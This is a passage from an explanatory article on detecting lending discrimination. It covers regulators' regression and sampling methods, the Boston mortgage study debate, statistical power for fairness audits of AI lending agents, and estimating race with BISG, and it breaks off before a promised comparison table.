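If the bank's answers are unconvincing, the OCC may find a violation, but it must refer the bank to the Justice Department only if it sees a pattern or practice of discrimination. Repeated or deliberate cases almost always qualify, with no minimum number of victims, but isolated or accidental ones don't. Two files can be enough to start a case, but a referral usually requires more, so examiners enlarge the sample when they have some evidence of a pattern but not enough to establish one.

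### What a regression of denials can show

For a bank with thousands of applications, the OCC may use a statistical model instead. The usual choice is logistic regression, which estimates the chance of denial from several factors at once:

P(denied) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ + cR))

Here x₁ to xₖ are credit factors such as income, debt and credit score. R is 1 for an applicant from the protected group and 0 for one from the comparison group. The analyst estimates a, the b's and c from the files. The race coefficient, c, measures how much the odds of denial differ between the two groups for applicants with the same recorded credit factors. If c is 0.7, the odds are about twice as high for the protected group, because e^0.7 is about 2. Then if a white applicant has a 10 percent chance of denial, a Black applicant with the same record has about an 18 percent chance.

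The analyst then tests whether c could be zero. A statistically significant result means that a value of c this far from zero would be unlikely if race made no difference once the model accounted for the recorded factors. Like a gap in approval rates, the result doesn't identify which applicants the bank wrongly denied.

A coefficient near zero doesn't prove that the bank is treating applicants fairly either. One branch may be harsh toward Black applicants while another is lenient, and the two effects cancel out in the total. The test can also miss a few badly treated applicants, as with the Apple Card.

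The hardest problem is deciding which factors to include in the regression. Suppose a bank denies 10 percent of applicants who have savings and 40 percent of those who don't, whatever their race. If 80 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants have savings, the bank will deny 16 percent of white applicants and 25 percent of Black applicants. A regression that leaves out savings will show that the odds of denial are 1.75 times as high for Black applicants. Adding savings eliminates the difference. Omitting a factor can also hide discrimination if the protected group is stronger on that factor.

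But adding every available factor can hide discrimination. A loan officer may have written "unstable income" in the files of Hispanic applicants whose pay was no more irregular than anyone else's. If the analyst treats that note as a credit factor, the regression will attribute the extra denials to it and the race coefficient will shrink, even though the officer discriminated by writing the note.

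This is one reason the OCC may have examiners read some files even when it has a model. They look for data errors and lending rules the model has missed. If the analyst can't add a missing factor to the model, the OCC considers whether the factor is closely related to race, whether it strongly affects the decision, and whether the bank applies it systematically. A factor that comes up in three files is unlikely to explain a gap across three thousand. The handbook warns examiners not to dismiss a statistical result just because the manual review turned up another explanation.

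### The dispute over the Boston mortgage study

The best-known argument about omitted variables began in 1992, when Alicia Munnell and three co-authors published *Mortgage Lending in Boston* at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. HMDA data showed that Black and Hispanic applicants in the Boston area were 2.7 times as likely as white applicants to be denied a mortgage, but included no credit histories. The researchers asked lenders for 38 more facts about each application in a large sample from 1990. Controlling for these facts reduced the ratio to about 1.6. A minority applicant with the same characteristics as the average white applicant had a 17 percent chance of denial, compared with 11 percent for the white applicant.

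So most of the original gap came from differences the lenders could lawfully consider, but a substantial part remained. Critics thought better data would remove that part too. In *Mortgage Lending to Minorities* (1998), Theodore Day and Stan Liebowitz pointed to errors in the data and to two facts missing from the main model: whether the lender had been able to verify the applicant's information, and whether the applicant's credit history met the lender's guidelines. They found that the evidence of discrimination weakened or disappeared after such corrections and additions.

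In *The Color of Credit* (2002), Stephen Ross and John Yinger reviewed the criticisms and concluded that they did not explain the gap away. One of their objections concerned the guidelines variable. The lender said whether an applicant had met the guidelines, so the answer could reflect the same bias as the denial or simply justify it. This is the same problem as with "unstable income". Including the variable may hide discrimination, but leaving it out may make an innocent lender look guilty. More data of the same kind would not settle this, because the disagreement is about what the variable means.

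Better records later narrowed the dispute. Since 2018, many mortgage lenders have had to report credit scores, debt-to-income ratios and the recommendations of automated underwriting software. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), by Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo, used these data and found that recorded risk factors explained most of the racial gap in denials, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. It also found signs that factors missing from the data explained some of the remainder. Lenders may discriminate less than they did in 1990, or the Boston study may have overstated the problem, but the newer data can't show how much each contributed to the smaller gap.

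### Errors in the OCC's own regressions

A regression that includes the right factors can still give wrong results because of how the analyst chose the files. In *The Effects of Choice-based Sampling and Small-sample Bias*, Dietrich (2001), then an economist at the OCC, reviewed 16 examinations in which the agency had tested whether race affected lending decisions. The banks had between 939 and 32,375 applications each, and the OCC had drawn samples of 212 to 716.

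The OCC had chosen files separately by race and outcome. This made sense because a simple random sample might have contained only a handful of minority denials. But a sample that includes a larger share of a group's denials than of its approvals makes that group's denial rate look too high. If this imbalance differs between groups, the race coefficient is wrong.

The counts for one of the banks in Dietrich's tables show the effect, even before any credit factors come in:

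| | All applications | OCC sample |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group, approved | 942 | 154 |
| Largest group, denied | 75 | 52 |
| Another group, approved | 249 | 48 |
| Another group, denied | 90 | 48 |
| Ratio of the odds of denial | 4.5 | 3.0 |

The OCC had taken about 69 percent of the denials in the largest group and only 53 percent in the other, while taking fairly similar shares of the approvals. As a result, the gap in the sample was a third smaller than the real one. The correction is a matter of arithmetic:

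corrected c = estimated c − ln[(n₁/N₁) / (n₀/N₀)] + ln[(m₁/M₁) / (m₀/M₀)]

In this formula, n₁ and N₁ are the protected group's denials in the sample and in the bank's full records, and n₀ and N₀ are the corresponding approvals. The m's and M's are the same counts for the comparison group. Statisticians had published the method years before these examinations, but the OCC had not used it.

Dietrich applied it to 29 tests for a racial effect, and the result changed in six. In five of these, the corrected test found a significant effect of race where the OCC had found none. In the sixth, the OCC had found a significant effect, but the corrected test did not. Some corrections were large, moving the coefficient by as much as 1.4, enough to multiply or divide the odds ratio by four.

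He also checked for a second error, because logistic regression tends to exaggerate effects when there are few files. He had the data to check 26 of the tests, and two significant results stopped being significant under assumptions he described as a worst case. The samples were smaller than the OCC had intended. It wanted at least 50 approvals and 50 denials for each racial group in a test, but in 58 of the 90 such sets of files (64 percent), fewer than 50 were usable.

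The five missed results probably mattered more than the others. When the OCC found a significant effect of race, examiners read the files thoroughly, which could expose a false alarm. When it found none, they usually did less. Dietrich didn't determine whether the five banks had discriminated, or whether the OCC would have reached different conclusions about them. But because of a statistical mistake, examiners had less reason to look closely at banks that needed more scrutiny.

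### What the GAO found in 2009

GAO examined the wider system after the subprime mortgage boom, reviewing files or summaries from 152 examinations. It found that examiners generally followed the common procedure. It did not judge whether they had read enough files or used the right methods, so its findings are more about the data and how the work was organized than about how accurate the tests were.

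The mortgage data didn't include credit scores, debt-to-income ratios or loan-to-value ratios. Officials said this was why many investigations turned out to be false alarms. The agencies tended to concentrate on mortgages because records of other loans usually didn't include race or sex. None of the data covered people who asked about a loan but gave up before applying, perhaps because a loan officer had been unhelpful. Regulators seldom sent testers posing as customers to check for this.

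The agencies also disagreed about what to look for. Five regulators used six methods of screening the same mortgage data, counting the Federal Reserve's common list as one. In 2007 the OCC's analysis flagged twice as many of the lenders it supervised for price gaps as the Federal Reserve's analysis did. Whether examiners visited a bank therefore depended partly on which agency had analyzed the data. Some of these differences may have been reasonable, since the regulators supervised different kinds of lenders.

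The agencies differed even more in how many lenders they referred to the Justice Department. From 2005, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Office of Thrift Supervision together referred more than 100, the OCC referred one, and the credit-union regulator referred none. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve were sometimes willing to refer a lender mainly on statistical evidence, while the OCC wanted its examiners to read files first. That can't fully explain the gap, because the Office of Thrift Supervision also read files first and still made referrals. National banks may have discriminated less, but given the errors Dietrich had found, the OCC's single referral isn't strong evidence of it.

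Regulators also did not give the most suspicious lenders the most attention. The Federal Reserve's screens for 2004 to 2007 flagged an average of 116 independent mortgage lenders a year. These lenders were not banks, so bank examiners did not visit them. HUD and the FTC, the two agencies mainly responsible for investigating them, had opened 22 investigations since 2005, more than half of which began only in 2009.

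Examinations were also slow. A bank reported its 2006 mortgage decisions in March 2007, and examiners were supposed to visit within 12 to 18 months after it appeared on a list of suspicious lenders. More than two years could pass before an examiner opened the file of an applicant denied in January 2006, and ECOA at the time gave people only two years to sue.

Congress and regulators have since dealt with some of these complaints. Mortgage data now include the missing credit information, and the time limit for lawsuits is five years. The CFPB took over fair-lending supervision of banks with more than $10 billion in assets.

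### Which of these faults would software share?

A lender that uses an AI agent can log and analyze every decision, so it doesn't need to sample by outcome and can avoid the main error that Dietrich found. But the error could easily return, because reading an agent's full record of a case takes time, and a reviewer might well pick 200 denials and 200 approvals to save money. The reviewer would then need to make the same correction.

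In nine of Dietrich's 90 sets of files, the bank had fewer than 50 applications available, so a monitor with a complete log would have been just as short of data. Information about race would also still be missing, and someone would still have to choose which factors to treat as legitimate.

Examiners spend much of a file review trying to work out what loan officers did outside the file, such as suggesting that an applicant count her overtime. This is easier to reconstruct with an AI agent, which can record every question it asks and every document it requests. But the monitor has to check these records too. If the agent asks one applicant to explain a gap in her income and denies another without asking, comparing only the final figures won't reveal the difference, just as it wouldn't with a human loan officer.

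To test older automated systems, examiners concentrate on cases in which an employee overrode the credit-scoring formula, because the formula itself gives the same score to the same inputs. For example, they find the lowest-scoring white applicant whom the bank approved despite a failing score, then check whether it denied any Black applicant with the same score or a higher one who could have been excused for the same reason. This works because the formula is separate from the employee's discretion. An AI agent that reads bank statements and decides whether income is "stable" uses discretion within the software, so a monitor would have to treat its decisions more like a loan officer's.

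The omitted-variable problem also depends on the kind of software. An engineer can list every input to a scoring formula, so a regression can include them all. But an agent may respond to the wording of a letter or the name of an employer, which nobody has coded as variables. Frequent updates also make testing harder, because examiners compare a bank's prices only within periods when its pricing rules stayed the same. If a lender changes its agent every two weeks, each version may make too few decisions to test.

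In the 2009 *Appendix*, the agencies also allowed something like a live monitor. In a "second review" program, a bank checks a proposed denial of an applicant from a protected group against approved applications from similarly qualified people in the comparison group. The reviewer could make sure that the bank was applying its ordinary standards, but could not give the protected group easier ones. A car lender would have trouble running such a program because it usually doesn't record applicants' race. But it could have software compare every marginal denial with earlier approvals, regardless of the applicant's group, and send denials that resemble approved applications to a loan officer before the denial letters go out.

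## How many decisions does it take to detect a disparity?

Software can compare a denial with earlier approvals as soon as one of them involves a similar file. A test of approval rates needs more decisions, because a gap between groups in the first few hundred may be due to chance. At a lender that makes 100 decisions a day, a moderate gap can take two months to detect and a small one more than a year.

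### Comparing two approval rates

Suppose a lender's agent approves 80 percent of men and 70 percent of women in the long run. In any particular month the observed rates will be somewhat higher or lower. The typical size of this chance error is the standard error. For the gap between two groups with true approval rates p₁ and p₂ and n decisions each, it is:

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

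An analyst who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm calls a gap statistically significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short of that line about half the time, so the test's power would be only 50 percent. Raising the power to 80 percent takes a true gap 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives:

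n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a gap between approval rates of 80 and 70 percent takes 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 decisions per group. For rates of 80 and 75 percent, it takes 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090. Halving the gap nearly quadruples the number of decisions needed, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

Other versions of the formula give slightly different answers. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a table from the MRC CBU, a Cambridge research unit, lists 295 decisions per group for the first case. It lists 201 for approval rates of 90 and 80 percent and 389 for 50 and 40 percent, because rates near 50 percent vary the most by chance.

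Groups are seldom the same size. If the smaller group makes up a share s of applicants and has approval rate p₂, the total number of decisions is:

N = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁)/(1 − s) + p₂(1 − p₂)/s] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 80 and 75 percent and a smaller group that makes up 10 percent of applicants, N is about 6,450 decisions, 645 of them from the smaller group. Collecting that many takes about two months at 100 decisions a day. The formula in the online *Two Proportions Sample Size Calculator* combines the two groups' rates when it sets the significance threshold, which lowers the total to about 5,910. With either formula, collecting more decisions from the larger group would barely help, because about nine-tenths of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group.

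The table gives the total number of decisions and the wait at 100 a day, when the larger group's approval rate is 80 percent:

| Smaller group's approval rate | Half of applicants | 10 percent of applicants | 2 percent of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent (10-point gap) | 580 (6 days) | 1,790 (18 days) | 8,400 (12 weeks) |
| 75 percent (5-point gap) | 2,180 (22 days) | 6,450 (2 months) | 29,950 (10 months) |
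| 78 percent (2-point gap) | 13,010 (4 months) | 37,170 (1 year) | 171,600 (nearly 5 years) |

Even after these waits, the test misses one real gap in five. A lender that tested for the 5-point gap after two weeks, with 140 applicants from the smaller group, would have about a 26 percent chance of finding it. The figures assume that the lender knows each applicant's group and tests only once. The wait is longer if the lender has to guess applicants' race or checks the gap every day.

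Researchers often work with less data than this. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) reports that studies of bias in higher-education software rarely test on more than 2,000 cases, and suggests that low power may explain why their results disagree. With 2,000 loan decisions, 10 percent of them about members of the group being checked, the smallest gap a test could detect with 80 percent power is about 9 percentage points.

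### Small and overlapping groups

Discrimination may affect people with a particular combination of characteristics, such as older Hispanic women, and these groups shrink quickly as characteristics are added. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using the hospital records of 5,000 patients. Of these, 2,689 were female, 620 were female and over 80, and only 6 were female, over 80 and Hispanic. Dividing the patients by sex, age band and race or ethnicity produced 32 groups, 8 of which had fewer than 10 people. At the same proportions, about eight of the 6,450 loan decisions above would concern Hispanic women over 80.

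Analysts usually drop small groups or merge them into "other". *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for checking model performance, lets the user set a minimum group size. This keeps unreliable figures out of the results, but it also means nobody looks at how the system treats the people in those groups.

Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated the limits of this "no-power" zone in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a system denies 30 percent of all applicants, it must deny at least 6 members of a group of 10 before the difference is significant. If it denies 90 percent, even denying every member of a group is not significant unless the group has at least 35 members. A hiring tool with that denial rate could therefore reject all 30 Native American women who applied without the difference being significant.

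Better formulas for the margin of error don't solve this. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that several standard methods, including the Wilson interval, remain accurate with as few as 10 cases. But if the agent approves 6 of 10 applicants, the Wilson interval for its true approval rate runs from 31 to 83 percent, which is wide enough to be consistent with either blatant discrimination or generous treatment.

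A small number of cases can still be strong evidence when the gap is extreme. The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development summarizes a 1981 ruling, *Story v. Massey-Ferguson*, about a company that discharged 14 hourly workers in a year. Eight of the 14 were Black, compared with 23 of the company's 253 hourly workers. The ruling held that there were too few discharges for a statistically significant conclusion, but a random selection of 14 of those 253 workers would include eight or more Black workers less than once in 100,000 tries.

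### Many tests and credit factors

A lender rarely runs just one test. Suppose it offers five kinds of loan and compares four minority groups with white applicants for each, which makes 20 tests. If the agent is fair and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent risk among the tests, leaving 0.25 percent for each. In the 5-point example, this raises the number of decisions needed from 6,450 to about 12,300. The lender's 100 daily decisions are also spread over five products, so if each product gets 20 a day, the wait grows from two months to about 20 months. A less strict method limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, which suits a lender that will check each alarm by reading files.

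Some audit software searches the data for groups that a model treats badly, instead of checking groups listed in advance. *FairTree* (2026) tested several such methods on simulated data in which the right answer was known. With its default setting, SliceLine found nothing in any of 24 conditions. A lender using that setting might well have taken the lack of findings as evidence that its model was fair. Another method had almost no power to detect moderate differences, while a third kept high power even when the minority was 20 percent of a sample of 500.

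Controlling for credit factors usually increases the number of decisions needed, for two reasons. First, it often shrinks the gap. If income and credit history explain 2 points of the 5-point gap, the remaining 3 points take nearly three times as many decisions to detect. Second, credit factors are correlated with group membership, which makes their effects harder to separate. If they account for 20 percent of the variation in who belongs to which group, the number of decisions needed rises by about another quarter. Factors that predict approvals well offset part of this increase by removing some of the random noise.

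Concentrating on marginal applicants, as examiners do, can shorten the wait. Suppose one application in five is marginal and the agent discriminates only in those cases. A 5-point gap overall is then a 25-point gap among marginal applicants, with approval rates of, for example, 60 and 35 percent. Detecting it takes about 320 marginal files, which this lender would receive in 16 days, instead of the 65 days it needs to detect the overall gap. But somebody has to identify the marginal files without relying on the agent's classifications, since a biased agent may have classified qualified applicants as clear rejections.

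### A significant gap and a large gap

A statistically significant gap can be small. Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of 90,000 white applicants and 78 percent of 10,000 Black applicants. That two-point gap is highly significant, though closing it would have meant approving only about 200 more Black applicants. A smaller lender that approves 72 of 90 white applicants and 6 of 10 Black applicants has a gap ten times as wide, but it isn't significant because there are so few applicants.

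The best-known rule about the size of a disparity is the four-fifths rule in the federal hiring guidelines. Agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The large lender in the example passes, because 78 divided by 80 is 0.975. The small lender fails because its ratio is 0.75, but it would have passed if it had approved one more Black applicant.

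Under the guidelines, a smaller difference may count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. People who apply only the ratio ignore these qualifications. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* (Greenberg, 1979) found that the ratio misses many real disparities and often flags fair practices. For example, if a lender's true approval rate is 80 percent for everyone, there is a 12 percent chance that it will approve six or fewer of its next ten Black applicants and fail the test. If the true rates are 80 and 70 percent, collecting more data makes the lender more likely to pass, because the ratio settles at 0.875, above the four-fifths threshold.

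The ratio is also a lenient test when approval rates are high. A lender that approves 98 percent of one group and 79 percent of another passes, even though it denies the second group more than ten times as often.

Ferrara and colleagues compared a fixed limit of 10 percentage points on the gap between groups with significance tests, using data about criminal defendants and about income. They split each dataset at random 20 times. For one small group, the gap exceeded the limit in roughly half the splits, depending on which people landed in the test data, but under their own test the evidence was consistently too weak to show unfairness. For a large group, a gap was statistically significant but below the limit. A monitor needs a significance test to check whether a gap is real and a size limit to check whether it is big enough to act on.

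The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to withdraw these guidelines. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. In July the commission's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The commission's summary says that the rescission would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

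### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Measures based on errors, such as equalized odds, need repayment data as well as decisions, and each uses only some of the applicants. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of how audits of medical software fail, notes that a comparison of detection rates depends on the number of positive cases in the smaller group, not on the group's size. If 16 percent of a group of 645 applicants would default, a test of how the agent treats future defaulters can use only about 103 of them.

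The lender then has to wait for the loans to finish. If approved borrowers from two groups default at true rates of 16 and 20 percent, and the smaller group receives 10 percent of the loans, the lender needs about 8,590 finished loans to detect the difference. At 80 approvals a day, it can issue that many in three and a half months. But if they are three-year loans, the last results arrive more than three years after the first decision, and by then the lender has probably replaced the agent several times. The lender could get an earlier answer from missed payments in the first few months, but some borrowers who miss a payment recover, and such recoveries may be more common in one group than in the other.

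A lender never learns whether the applicants it denied would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the system's own decisions determine which outcomes, or labels, anyone observes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses data from LendingClub, an online lender that rejected 337,277 of 390,644 applications from 2012, leaving their outcomes unknown. It issued the other 53,367 as loans, and 8,644 of those borrowers defaulted.

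Based on these figures, LendingClub may have turned away anywhere from none of the good payers, if no rejected applicant would have repaid, to 88 percent of them, if every rejected applicant would have. The true share is surely somewhere in between, but no number of additional rejected applications would narrow the range. Comparing rejected applicants with borrowers is also difficult because LendingClub recorded them differently. For instance, it recorded the amount requested for rejected applicants but the loan amount, which may be lower, for borrowers.

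Testing a model only on approved applicants can therefore mislead. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites studies in which such tests systematically misrepresented the accuracy and fairness of credit models across all applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a model may look most accurate where accuracy matters most, for example if the people whom judges denied bail would not have reoffended.

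One remedy is to predict the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a second model to estimate whether each rejected person would have succeeded, then measures fairness on the completed data. But the second model has to learn from people the first one accepted. If the first model has denied nearly every seasonal worker, the second has few seasonal workers' repayment records to learn from.

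A lender could instead approve a few applicants at random whom it would otherwise deny. This gives unbiased data, but the data accumulate slowly and some of the loans default. In the example with rates of 80 and 75 percent, a lender that approved one in 50 of these applicants would learn about 150 outcomes a year, about 18 of them from the smaller group.

### Ways to manage with fewer decisions

The most developed remedy is to let small groups borrow information from larger ones. Hierarchical models do this by treating each group's true rate as one of a family of related rates. In the simplest version, the estimate for a group is a weighted average:

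estimate = w × (group's own rate) + (1 − w) × (overall rate), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ measures how much true rates vary between groups, σ²/n is the chance variation in the group's own rate, and n is the size of the group. Suppose the overall approval rate is 80 percent, τ is 5 points and σ² is 0.16. If the lender approved 60 percent of a group of 25, w is 0.28 and the estimate is about 74 percent. If the group had 1,000 people and the same approval rate, w is 0.94 and the estimate is about 61 percent. The larger the group, the closer the estimate is to the group's own rate.

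Herlihy and colleagues used a more flexible version that also shares information between groups with a characteristic in common, so that estimates for older Hispanic women draw on data from other older patients and other Hispanic patients. In their hospital data, it gave much more accurate estimates for groups of 25 or fewer, and margins of error up to 20 percent narrower on average. Narrowing the margins by 20 percent without this method would have required about 56 percent more patients. Even with it, estimates for a group of six patients would still be unreliable. They found no group differences in how often the model missed high-risk patients, but rightly concluded that they had too little data to tell whether any existed.

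Lenders that buy the same agent could also pool their results. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs only each lender's group averages and counts, so nobody has to share applicants' files. In a test on a model that predicted incomes from census data in 50 states and territories, pooling with a tenth of the data typically halved the error of the estimates and made them worse in only two places. On a speech-recognition task, it cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

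Pulling small groups' estimates toward the average makes treatment look more equal than it is, as Khodak and colleagues acknowledge. Every method of this kind has this drawback. In the example above, the observed gap of 20 points shrinks to less than 6. The smaller figure is the best guess if most such gaps are due to chance, but it is wrong for a small group that the agent really does treat badly. A lender that publishes only the pooled estimate, without a margin of error, could unintentionally hide that treatment.

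Comparing scores instead of decisions can also save time, because a score shows how close each case was to the cutoff. The online guide *Sample Size for Comparing Two Groups* gives a formula for comparing averages, which applies to scores. Suppose an agent's scores follow a bell curve in both groups, and a difference in average score produces approval rates of 80 and 75 percent. Detecting the difference takes about 560 applicants per group using scores, compared with 1,090 using decisions. If one group makes up 10 percent of applicants, the wait falls from two months to one. But some agents produce no scores. When they do, a difference among applicants far from the cutoff may not change any decisions, and the discrimination may happen after the scoring, when the agent decides whose explanation to accept.

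An engineer can also generate as many test applications as the budget allows and send them to the agent in an afternoon. This removes the wait and lets the engineer make small groups as large as needed. But the tests don't include real applicants or real repayments, and the result depends on what the engineer chooses to vary. Roy and colleagues built synthetic patients with known biases and tried to trace those biases by altering the data fields they thought the model was using as proxies. They classified all 144 cases correctly when they altered the right fields, but found none of 48 biased cases when they altered the wrong ones, and nothing in the output indicated the error. A lender that varies only names could likewise miss bias in an agent that responds to zip codes.

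### Volume, speed and the smallest visible gap

When a group makes up 10 percent of applicants and approval rates are near 80 percent, the smallest gap a lender can expect to detect after N decisions is roughly 400/√N percentage points. A lender that makes 100 decisions a day can detect a gap of about 7.5 points after a month and 2 points after a year. At 1,000 decisions a day, it can detect a gap of 2.2 points after a month. At 10 a day, it needs a year to detect a gap of 7 points, so reviewing individual files would be a better way to look for disparities.

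A lender can detect a disparity sooner by accepting more false alarms. If it accepts a 20 percent risk of a false alarm instead of 5 percent, detecting the 5-point gap takes about 3,710 decisions, or 37 days. The higher risk is reasonable if an alarm only leads someone to read files, but not if it shuts down the agent.

Whoever runs the test should also decide what an inconclusive result means. If a lender passes whenever nobody finds a significant gap, it has a reason to collect less data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes fairness measures that reward collecting more. A regulator could, for example, ask the lender to show that any gap is smaller than 5 points. A lender that treats both groups equally would need about 6,100 decisions to show this, close to the number needed to detect a 5-point gap.

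Higher volume shortens the wait, but it doesn't reduce the number of people affected before the test can detect a gap. Detecting the 5-point gap takes 645 applicants from the smaller group, whether they arrive in a week or a year, and about 32 of them will have been denied loans they would have got at the other group's approval rate. There would be about 18 such denials for a 10-point gap and about 74 for a 2-point gap.

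## What happens when race has to be guessed from names and addresses?

The waiting times above assume that the lender knows each applicant's group. But a car lender usually doesn't know applicants' race, because Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about it except on mortgage applications. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that rules against discrimination often block the collection of the data that would reveal it.

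Regulators, lenders and researchers therefore estimate race from information the lender already has, usually a surname and an address. The name and address serve as proxies for race in the analysis, whether or not the lender used them in its decisions.

### How the formula works

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues developed for research on health care. It starts with the racial makeup of everyone in the country who has the applicant's surname, then adjusts for where the applicant lives:

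P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σₖ P(k | s) × P(g | k)

Here r is a racial or ethnic group, s is the surname and g is the area. P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in area g. The sum runs over all groups so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 40 percent of people with the same surname as the woman who wanted the car loan are Black and 60 percent are white. Suppose also that the percentage of the country's Black residents who live in her area is three times the percentage of its white residents who live there. The probability that she is Black is then (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67 percent.

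If an applicant's name and address suggest a two in three chance that she is Black, a program that labels her Black has a one in three chance of being wrong. But among 300 applicants with the same probability, about 200 will be Black, so an analyst can estimate the number of Black applicants without knowing which ones they are.

An address can also lower the estimate. About 22 percent of Americans named Smith are Black, but for a Smith in California the figure falls to 17 percent, because the state is home to about 6 percent of the country's Black adults and 8 percent of its white adults. (Real estimates use much smaller areas, often a few blocks.)

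The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. This assumption fails when relatives who share a surname live near each other. The census surname list includes only names held by at least 100 people, which leaves out about 10 percent of the population. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) notes that many of the missing surnames belong to minority groups, whom the census also tends to undercount.

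A variant called BIFSG also uses the first name, multiplying each racial group's term by the share of that group with that first name. This helps with people whose surnames reveal little about their race, but many first names are missing from the available data. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that the most common source, a list of 4,250 first names, lacked five of the seven distinctively Black names they looked up.

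### The test on mortgage applicants

The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) checked BISG against mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their race. About 12 percent of the applications dropped out, almost all because the surname was not on the census list. The results for the other 190,435 applicants, grouped here into wider bands, were:

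| Estimated chance of being Black | Applicants | Reported being Black | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 percent | 160,733 | 1,466 | 1 percent |
| 10 to 50 percent | 19,988 | 3,311 | 17 percent |
| 50 to 80 percent | 4,504 | 2,464 | 55 percent |
| 80 percent or more | 5,210 | 4,630 | 89 percent |

BISG was good at ranking applicants by how likely they were to be Black. When one Black applicant and one other applicant were picked at random, the Black applicant had the higher estimate 95 percent of the time. BISG also did better than surname or address alone.

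It was much less reliable about individuals in the middle of the range. Of the 1,417 people with an estimate between 60 and 70 percent, only 765, or 54 percent, reported being Black, so a program that labeled all of them Black would have been wrong nearly half the time. The woman with the car loan would have been in this group.

Adding up the probabilities also overestimated the number of Black applicants, giving 14,262 when 11,871 reported being Black, an excess of 20 percent. For Hispanic applicants the excess was only 4 percent. The overestimates probably arose, according to the CFPB, because census figures describe the whole population, while mortgage applicants are more likely to be white. Car buyers may resemble the population more closely, but car lenders have no record of race to check this against.

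BISG hardly works for some groups. Of the 248 applicants who reported being American Indian or Alaska Native, 238 had an estimated probability below 10 percent of belonging to that group. Only six people in the whole sample had an estimated probability of 80 percent or more, and only one of them had reported belonging to the group.

### The Ally case

The best-known use of BISG came before the CFPB published this test. In December 2013, Ally, a large car-loan company, agreed to pay $98 million, including $80 million for borrowers, to settle claims that it had charged minority borrowers more. Ally bought loans from car dealers and let the dealers add to the interest rate. There was no record of the borrowers' race, so the CFPB used BISG to estimate how much more minority borrowers had paid. Similar cases against Honda's finance company, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota's finance company followed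 in 2015 and 2016.

Auto Finance News' *CFPB Publishes Methodology For Determining Race* recounts an early complaint that the CFPB had accused lenders without explaining how it determined a borrower's race. The CFPB published its 2014 report partly in response. The dispute continued, and in 2015 the Republican staff of a House committee put "junk science" in the title of its report on the cases.

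The more serious objection was that BISG exaggerates disparities. Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane concluded this in a 2014 study for the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, and Yan Zhang published a similar finding in 2018. Both studies used mortgage data, which made it possible to compare results based on BISG with results based on reported race.

The trade group had an interest in the answer, but Zhang's result points the same way. Neither study shows how far off the Ally estimate was, since nobody has the true race of Ally's borrowers, and no court examined the method because the case was settled. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021) later assessed BISG and commercial demographic data on about half of all US credit consumers to find a reliable baseline. It concluded, in the words of its subtitle, that "The Available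 Data Do Not Meet Analytical Requirements".

### Threshold, weighting and regression

How far a disparity estimate is off depends on what the analyst does with the probabilities as well as on how good they are. There are three common choices:

- **Threshold:** label everyone above some cutoff, such as 50 or 80 percent, as a member of the group, then compare approval rates.
- **Weighting:** count a person with a 67 percent chance of being Black as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white one.
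- **Regression:** estimate how approvals change as the probability of being Black rises, then extend the line from 0 to 100 percent.

An example from *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) shows how these differ. A town has a rich neighborhood with 70 white and 30 Black applicants and a poor one with 30 white and 70 Black applicants. The analyst knows only where each person lives. The table shows the gap in approval rates, in percentage points, for three lenders. The first and third lenders and their threshold figures come from the paper. The second lender is an addition, and the other figures use the same arithmetic.

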